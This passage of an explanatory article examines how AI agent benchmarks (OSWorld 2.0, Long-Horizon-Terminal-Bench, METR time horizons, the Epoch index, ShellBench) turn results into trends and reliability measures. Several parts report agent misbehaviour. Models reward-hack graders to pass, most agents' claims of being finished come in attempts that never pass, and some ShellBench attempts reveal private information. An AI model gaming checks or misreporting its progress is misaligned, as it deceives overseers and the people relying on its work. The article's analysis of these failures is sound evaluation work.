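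*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation produces mostly partial credit and few completed tasks. GPT-5.5's results support this, because its completion rate stayed near 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. The comparison between models is less clear, because Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and gained five points of partial credit but nearly eight points of full completion. They are different models, so we can't attribute either gain to computation alone. The figures fit the more limited conclusion that strong agents earn about half the credit with relatively few tokens, then use many more for each further task they complete. Beyond GPT-5.5's level, each further percentage point of completion came with roughly 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task.

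Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No agent in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer. Partial scores stayed high even on the longest tasks. Small mistakes that accumulate over many steps would produce this pattern, and the logs contain many of them. On the reimbursement task, Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through a long series of screens but submitted the claim with some details of daily allowances and attachments wrong. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

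Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents, with average partial credit below 0.3. Some required the agent to close a pop-up window that kept moving. By the time the agent had seen a screenshot and decided where to click, the window had moved.

Because the benchmark has two scores, comparing one with the other can create a false trend. Suppose the developer of a newer model announces a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and that this is partial credit. Compared with the earlier record of 20.6% for full completion, performance seems to have more than tripled. The right comparison is with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, which makes the gain about 18 points. Even that comparison requires the same tasks, harness and step limit.

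We also can't work out the newer model's completion rate from its overall partial score of 72.6%. If its unfinished tasks averaged 43% credit, as Opus 4.8's did, it would have completed about 52% of tasks, but if they averaged 70%, it would have completed only about 9%. A user deciding whether to hand over the work would want to know which rate is right.

### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: why attempts stop short

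In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, agents work by typing commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. The 46 tasks include repairing scientific software, reproducing experiments and playing long games. Seventeen models each attempted every task once, with a 90-minute limit. The main pass mark was 0.95, and the researchers also reported how many attempts scored exactly 1.0.

Grok 4.5 did best, with an average score of 0.51. It reached 0.95 on 28.3% of tasks and 1.0 on 19.6%. Across all models, only 6.4% of attempts reached 0.95, and 31% scored below 0.05. The remaining 63% made some progress without passing. There were 90 near misses, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, and 50 passes. Kimi K2.6 passed nothing but had five near misses, the best scoring 0.94.

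Li and colleagues expect near misses like these to be an early sign of improvement as models advance. That is plausible, but one round of testing can't confirm it. The near misses also aren't all independent evidence. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left, and they may all have missed the same requirement.

Those seven had stopped too early, but most failed attempts ran out of time. Of the 732 attempts that fell short of the pass mark, 660 were classified by how they ended. In 79% of these, the agent was still working when the 90 minutes expired. These agents were generally not close to finishing, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In another 19% (124 attempts), the agent stopped on its own, and in 14 of those it had a score of at least 0.75. Faults in the harness ended the remaining 3%.

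The successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), corrected faults in the original tasks and grading software, added 31 tasks, and doubled the time limit to three hours. In most of the new tasks, the agent sees what a working scientific or engineering program produces in six situations and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The grader tests the agent's program on three situations the agent hasn't seen. The grader also scores the work every 30 minutes, so the researchers can follow an attempt's progress.

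GPT-6 Astra had the highest average partial score of the 15 models, at 0.69. It scored at least 0.95 on 48.1% of the 77 tasks and 1.0 on 42.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.67 and scored at least 0.95 on 41.6% of tasks. On other tests, a partial score near 0.7 can accompany quite different completion rates. On the longest tasks in *Beyond pass@1*, a Mistral model averaged 0.70 and fully completed 61%. Those tasks had only a few subtasks each, so there were fewer ways to fall just short.

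GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both versions of the terminal benchmark, so its results show how much a score can change when the model stays the same. It passed 7 of the 46 original tasks in the first version. In the second, it passed 14 of 47, which were the original 46 plus one more. The longer time limit explains little of the rise, because after one hour the model already averaged 0.53 on these tasks, above the first version's top score, Grok 4.5's 0.51 after 90 minutes. The corrected tasks or different settings probably account for much of it. Someone who put both results on one chart might mistake the effect of those changes for progress in AI.

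The half-hourly scores show that slow progress often continued. The average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, and 42% of successes came after the first hour. Attempts that never passed also kept improving on average. But 65 finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can undo earlier work.

More time didn't fix most failures. About 800 attempts used the full three hours and still fell short, and no model solved 24 of the tasks. Half of those 24 asked the agent to find and repair faults in an existing analysis. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sustained debugging rather than a single missing last step. Agents also judged their own progress poorly. The harness checked each claim that the work was done and sent the agent back if it wasn't, and 92% of these claims came in attempts that never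 passed. This unfinished work is expensive for a customer, because between 83% and 99% of each model's estimated cost went on tasks it didn't solve.

### From steps to completion

The number of steps an agent completed is not enough to work out how often it should finish the whole task. Suppose a task has 32 steps in a fixed order, the same number as a simulated network exercise that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models. An agent completes 16 steps on average, and each attempt ends at the first step it fails.

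If every step is equally hard, an agent that completes 16 of the 32 steps on average has a success rate of about 95.3% per step. Its chance of completing all 32 is that rate raised to the 32nd power, or about 22%.

But very different agents can average 16 steps. One might pass the first 16 steps in every attempt and always fail the seventeenth, so it never completes the task. Another might fail at the first step in half its attempts and complete all 32 steps in the rest, for a completion rate of 50%. That is the highest rate possible with this average, because each completed attempt contributes 32 steps. An average of 16 is therefore consistent with any completion rate from 0% to 50%. The 19% comes from the assumption that all steps are equally hard.

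One hard step also changes what to expect from the next model. If all steps are equally hard, raising the per-step success rate from 95% to 97% increases the average to 20 steps and the completion rate to 38%. The same general improvement might have no effect on the agent stuck at step 17. But if the remaining 15 steps are easy, a later model that learns step 17 could go from never completing the task to nearly always completing it.

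These estimates are also hard to test with only a few attempts. An agent with a true completion rate of 19% would fail all of ten attempts about 12% of the time, so ten failures wouldn't refute the estimate. Suppose a stronger agent averages 22 steps. If all steps are equally hard, it should finish about 46% of attempts. An agent with that rate would still finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, so three completions would be only weak evidence of a shortfall. Three out of ten is compatible with true rates from about 7% to 65%.

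Khanal and colleagues tested a similar calculation on real results from ten models and 396 tasks. They assumed that long tasks have about four times as many steps as short ones, so a model's success rate on long tasks should be its rate on short tasks raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33%, but the model achieved only 22%. They attribute such shortfalls to persistent mistakes, because agents tend to keep a wrong idea once they have formed it.

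The other results don't support a general shortfall on long tasks. Eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model completed 63% of long tasks, against a prediction of 30%. Clustered errors would tend to raise the completion rate for a given success rate per step, so Qwen's shortfall may simply mean that its long tasks contained harder steps.

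Publishing where each benchmark attempt stopped can make this inference much safer. If the stopping points are spread along the task, it is at least reasonable to assume that the steps are equally hard. If most attempts end at the same step, the forecast depends on whether later systems can do that step, and the average number of steps completed is weak evidence of that.

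## How are successes and failures turned into a trend?

A benchmark can show progress only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the models tested. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so no set of similarly difficult tasks can show how far AI has come since 2019. Researchers therefore use methods that cover a wider range of difficulty. One method orders tasks by how long they take people and finds how long the tasks can get before a model stops succeeding. Another combines results from many benchmarks and uses the scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

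### From test results to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the scale based on human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share trades run thirty times faster.

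METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. When several people completed a task, METR used the geometric mean of their times, which is less sensitive to a single slow person than an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it estimated how long those would take people.

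Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the team set the passing score at human level. On the eight-hour research tasks, for example, it was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. The method therefore ignores partial credit within an attempt. It can still show gradual improvement because the tasks vary widely in length. A model that can't yet do eight-hour tasks may pass many of the two-hour ones.

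The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, the curve depends on the ratio of *t* to *h*, and going from one hour to two changes *x* by the same amount as going from eight to sixteen.

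For a model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so *x* is 0.6 × (−2), or −1.2, and the probability of success is 23%. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so *x* is +1.2 and the probability is 77%. In practice, researchers start with the passes and failures, and a computer finds the horizon and slope that fit them best. If a model passes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at four hours, even if nobody gave the model a four-hour task.

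The table shows what happens to the score on 16-hour tasks as the horizon keeps doubling and the slope stays at 0.6.

| Time horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% |
| 2 hours | 14% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 65% |
| 64 hours | 77% |
| 128 hours | 86% |

Each row represents the same amount of progress on the horizon scale, but the score rises by six points between the first two rows and by fifteen in the middle. If horizons double every four months, the success rate on 16-hour tasks rises from 23% to 65% in a year. A reader who sees only the current 77% failure rate may conclude that models are a long way from doing such work.

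The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and AI agents usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon can reliably pass some four-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

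The researchers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For example, if the horizon rises from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, it has doubled 2.4 times, or about once every 3.7 months. The regression estimates the doubling time from all the models together.

### How fast has the horizon grown?

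In the 2025 paper, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace.

In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which had a fairly small effect, and remeasured 14 of the models.

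| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 there were 5.7 doublings on the original estimates and 6.5 on the new ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the difference came from METR's choice of tasks. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values are not final.

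The newest figures come from a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published for METR on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, along with open-ended tasks on which models did less well. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are press accounts, and Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

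People who quote METR can therefore give very different doubling times, depending on which version and starting year they use. The last column below shows how much the horizon would grow in two years at each rate.

| Version | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 | 207 days | 12-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
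| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |
| November 2026 update, as reported | not stated | 3.6 months | about 100-fold |

The 89-day figure is the least certain of METR's own figures. It covers less than two years and few models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. Kwa and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that they had little confidence in a trend fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025, because only seven of those models were at the frontier.

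The November report also allows a rough check of the original trend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days would give a horizon of about 13 hours by November 2026. A working week is about 40 hours, three times as long. Some of the difference may come from the new tasks and estimated times, but so far the seven-month trend has been too slow.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in mid-2027. This assumes that the trend continues and that the estimated human times are about right.

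### Running out of hard tasks

Recent horizons are much less certain than older ones because the test contains few tasks that the newest models fail. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which made many people think progress was speeding up. Lee thinks the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact, and David Rein of METR also stressed that the estimate was very noisy.

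To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a test had 31 tasks of 16 hours each and the success curve had a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass about 15 or 16 of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 20. But random variation in which tasks are chosen typically shifts such a count by nearly three, so even a doubling of the horizon is hard to detect. Running each task more often helps only a little, because a model passes many tasks every time and fails many others every time. Adding easy tasks doesn't help, because both models pass nearly all of them.

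Adding more long tasks narrows the uncertainty. In the original version, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. After METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Scoring rules also matter more near the top of the test's range. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such attempts, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. A hypothetical model completes half of its 16-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 15% and fails the other 35%. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 16 hours if researchers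 count the cheating as failure, 32 hours if they count it as success, and about 24 hours if they leave those attempts out.

Now suppose a stronger model completes 80% of these tasks honestly, cheats on 15% and fails 5%. Its horizon is about 80 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 480 hours if it counts as success. Both models cheat on the same share of tasks, but counting cheating as success doubles the weaker model's horizon and multiplies the stronger model's by six. Readers therefore need to know how the testers handled cheating before they compare two very long horizons, especially if the horizons come from different reports.

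### Do the objections affect the level or the slope?

Some critics think the trend has worse problems than noise. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR has acknowledged many of these problems, so the dispute is mainly about how much of the trend is still valid despite them.

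The number of hours assigned to a task depends on who is timed doing it. In a small experiment with repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the system.

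But if contractors are slower by the same factor on short and long tasks, the doubling time doesn't change. Multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number, so the line on the logarithmic chart keeps its slope. Forecasts would still shift later. If horizons double every four months, those measured in maintainers' time would trail those measured in contractors' time by about 9 to 17 months.

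An independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this distinction by varying how the human times enter the calculation. METR uses only successful human attempts, although when a person gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

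Errors that depend on the length of the task are more likely to distort the doubling time. For example, when Kwa and colleagues at METR applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Annotators had estimated the SWE-bench times, and they particularly underestimated how long the easiest repairs would take a contractor. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, so progress looked faster than it was.

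A similar error could affect METR's recent figures, because it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are twice the true times and those for short tasks are right, the newest models are credited with one doubling too many. Over two years at the 89-day rate, that would mean about seven doublings instead of eight, and a true doubling time of about 100 days. The true trend could also be faster than reported if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

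Witkin's objection to the tasks themselves is harder to settle. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program grades every task, none involves other people or agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or severely punish a mistake. One of the paper's main authors adds another problem in a note for METR about the method's limits. AI developers can train models on tasks similar to those a program can grade, so benchmarks made of such tasks are likely to overstate how models perform elsewhere. The author also reports that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual display.

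Kwa and colleagues tried to find out whether unrealistic tasks also distort the trend. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar pace to the rest. This suggests that messiness lowers models' performance without slowing their improvement. The evidence is limited, though, because a program could grade even the messiest of these tasks.

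Data from real work would be a better guide. Faisal describes the writer Ramez Naam's analysis of figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the real-world horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Those gaps are a little over five doublings. If the horizon on real work grew at the rate reported in November, models would close them in about a year and a half, but a comparison made at one time can't show whether it is growing that fast.

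METR's note makes a narrower claim than many people who share the graph do. Its author says he doesn't know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is three and a half hours or six and a half, and that a horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. He also doubts that anyone can say much about horizons of months or years, because projects of that length usually involve working with other people and none of METR's tasks do. He does defend the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

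That claim holds up well against Witkin's criticism. Horizons on these tasks have grown by a factor of several thousand, far more than any plausible bias in the human times could explain. The graph is good evidence that models which failed one-hour software tasks of this kind were followed within months, rather than decades, by models that passed them, though Witkin is right that it can't show by itself when AI will replace a profession.

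### Many benchmarks on one scale

Timing people is slow and expensive, and it may be impractical for tasks of a week or more. A capability index avoids this by estimating a test's difficulty from models' results on it. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

The statistical method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. A pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, and the theory provides a way to compare them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a related index of mathematical ability, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

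*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *a* × (*θ* − *b*).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the slope of the question's curve. METR uses the same curve, with the model's horizon in place of ability and human time in place of difficulty. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, so each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope.

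The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1. Benchmark A has a difficulty of 130 and benchmark B a difficulty of 150.

| Model's ability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 27% | 5% |
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

Suppose one model scores 73% on A and has never taken B, while another scores 50% on B and has never taken A. The second model has the higher ability in the table, 150 compared with 140, even though its percentage is lower. A score of 27% on B corresponds to the same ability as 73% on A, so it is informative even though a threshold reading would count it as a failure.

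The table also shows why a benchmark becomes less useful at high scores. When ability rises from 150 to 170, the score on A rises by only 10 points, from 88% to 98%, while the score on B rises by 38 points. Someone who followed only A would think progress had nearly stopped.

A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. With a slope of 0.1, a model's score rises from 5% to 95% over about 59 points of ability. With a slope of 0.3, the same rise takes about 20 points. The steeper benchmark separates models more sharply within that range, but models below it all score close to 0% and models above it close to 100%.

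Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. This works only if enough models have taken more than one benchmark. If every old model had taken only A and every new model only B, we couldn't tell whether the new models were stronger or B was easier.

Scores that include partial credit or lucky guesses need some preparation. For an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code, Epoch AI first subtracted what a model could get by guessing and then rescaled the rest:

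adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (maximum score − guessing score).

Correcting a score for guessing uses the same calculation as subtracting the score of an agent that does nothing. Any result below the guessing level becomes zero. The corrected score doesn't show whether the remaining points came from finished tasks or from parts of unfinished ones, so a capability index reflects the scoring decisions of every benchmark in it.

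An index's units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, in line with the ECI. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and the scores don't correspond to any particular job. A time horizon uses a unit people understand, though its value depends on which people METR timed. An index doesn't require human times, but it shows only which models are ahead and how large the gaps between them are relative to one another.

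### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI used both kinds of scale to test whether AI progress had accelerated. It compared eight curves that might describe the data for each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, its mathematics index and its WeirdML index.

The simplest candidate was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress or, for the time horizon, a constant doubling time. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. A third allowed a single bend at whatever date fitted best. The remaining five curved upwards, each more sharply than the one before: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

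A flexible curve will nearly always match past data better than a straight line, even if its bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on those released over the following six months. It then added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the period, would change which curve predicted best.

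On three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The two-line curve did best across the three, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. On METR's scale, that would make their doubling time a half to a third as long as that of other models. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

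This affects how far we can trust an extrapolation. The curve that predicted best depends on distinguishing reasoning models from other models, which forecasters could not do until the first reasoning models were released in 2024. Someone who fitted a straight line at the start of that year would have predicted too little progress, and could not have known this from the earlier data. A future change could also slow the trend. METR sees no sign of a slowdown in its data but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so we can't tell from the data where a ceiling might be.

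Some later evidence suggests that progress has sped up at one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of the ECI.

The three measures that accelerated all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they aren't three independent confirmations. In both fields a program can check the answer, which lets developers train models by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated their training on working under such limits, which may be why progress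 there kept its earlier pace. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so the analysis might also have missed a real acceleration.

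## How reliable must success be before it counts?

Most of the time horizons in the previous section use a 50% success rate, but few employers would let an agent file expense claims if it got half of them wrong.

In the example of the twenty office tasks, though, a 50% average could come from a steady agent, which always passes the same ten tasks and fails the other ten, or from an erratic one, which has an even chance of passing each task. The employer can tell them apart only by repeating the tasks and recording each task's results separately.

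Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. One measure, often written pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts passes. The other, pass^k, counts it only if all *k* attempts pass. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, independently each time, then

- probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- probability of success every time = *p*ᵏ

| Attempts per task | Steady agent, either measure | Erratic agent, at least one success | Erratic agent, success every time |
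|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Over eight attempts, the erratic agent looks almost perfect if it has to succeed at least once and useless if it has to succeed every time. Success at least once is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a good result and throw the rest away, as with a software repair that can be checked by running tests. It also suits a tester who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. Success every time is the better measure for work that nobody checks. Three versions of an expense claim don't help an employee if she has to work out which one is right.

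Neither measure can be calculated from the average alone. Someone who knew only that the steady agent passes 50% of attempts might cube that figure and expect it to succeed three times in a row on 12.5% of tasks, but it does so on 50%.

### ShellBench: three attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports all three rates for 100 everyday tasks, based on common requests among more than 10 million messages to personal AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to use a folder of e-mails, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date, to pick a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at. An AI judge grades most of the tasks against a list of requirements, and an attempt fails if it misses any of them. In November 2026 the team tested twelve models in five harnesses, with three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each level.

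The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. The table compares its results with those that a perfectly steady agent and a uniformly erratic one would get with the same average.

| | Single attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Steady agent with the same average | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Erratic agent with the same average | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |
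| Average of all models and harnesses | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

Astra is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. It passed all three attempts in about 49% of cases, failed all three in 25%, and had mixed results in the remaining 26%. The claim that the best model succeeded every time on fewer than half the tasks is true of its average over the five harnesses. Its rate was above half in three of them, reaching 54.7% in Codex, but was only 37.7% in Claude Code.

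Models with nearly the same average pass rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. In the OpenClaw harness, Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3%, but Muse Wonder Full passed all three attempts in only 24.3% of cases, compared with 32.3% for Opus 5.5. With only 100 tasks, some of that gap may be due to chance, but a ranking by single attempts would not show it.

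The scores make some of the unreliability look worse than it is. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name every file behind the decision, which the user had asked them to do. Some of the mixed results probably also come from inconsistent grading. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

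Three successes are also weak evidence that an agent will keep succeeding. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time will pass it three times in a row about 51% of the time. The share of tasks that Astra could repeat for a year without a mistake must therefore be lower than 48.8%, perhaps much lower.

### Have agents become more reliable?

The distinction would matter less to a forecaster if agents became more reliable as fast as they became more capable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the team's overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains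 in customer service and hardly any on GAIA.

That score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result each time, in a similar way and at a similar cost. Robustness is whether it succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA it was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

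A user needs to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an agent succeeds on 90% of claims and flags the others as uncertain, staff can take those over. If it is equally confident about every claim, someone has to check them all.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on each task by taking the share of attempts that passed, *p*, and calculating (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. They chose this formula to separate reliability from ability. But as an agent learns a hard task, its score can fall from 1 to 0 before rising back to 1, so the consistency result needs careful reading.

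Suppose last year's agent always passed two out of ten tasks and always failed the other eight. This year's agent still always passes those two and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others. The average success rate rises from 20% to 60%, and the rate of three successes in a row rises from 20% to 30%, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.2. Consistency can therefore stay flat or fall while agents make real progress towards reliable work. This doesn't explain the sensitivity to rewording. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

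How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. As Rabanser's team points out, programmers widely use coding assistants that make mistakes, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but unacceptable working on its own. The number of tasks also matters, because an agent that files 200 claims a month and gets 99% right will still make two mistakes a month on average.

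The employer might tolerate two late claims but not two payments to the wrong person. In ShellBench, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement still broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing private information. American aviation regulators set an extremely strict standard for catastrophic failures, aiming for no more than one in a billion flight hours.

### From 50% to 99%

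No test has measured how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below 99%. Any answer therefore comes from extending a curve beyond the data, and different curves give very different answers.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple curve in 2025. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. This is the *p*ⁿ rule with minutes in place of steps. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, its probability of success on a task of length *t* is

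2^(−*t*/*h*).

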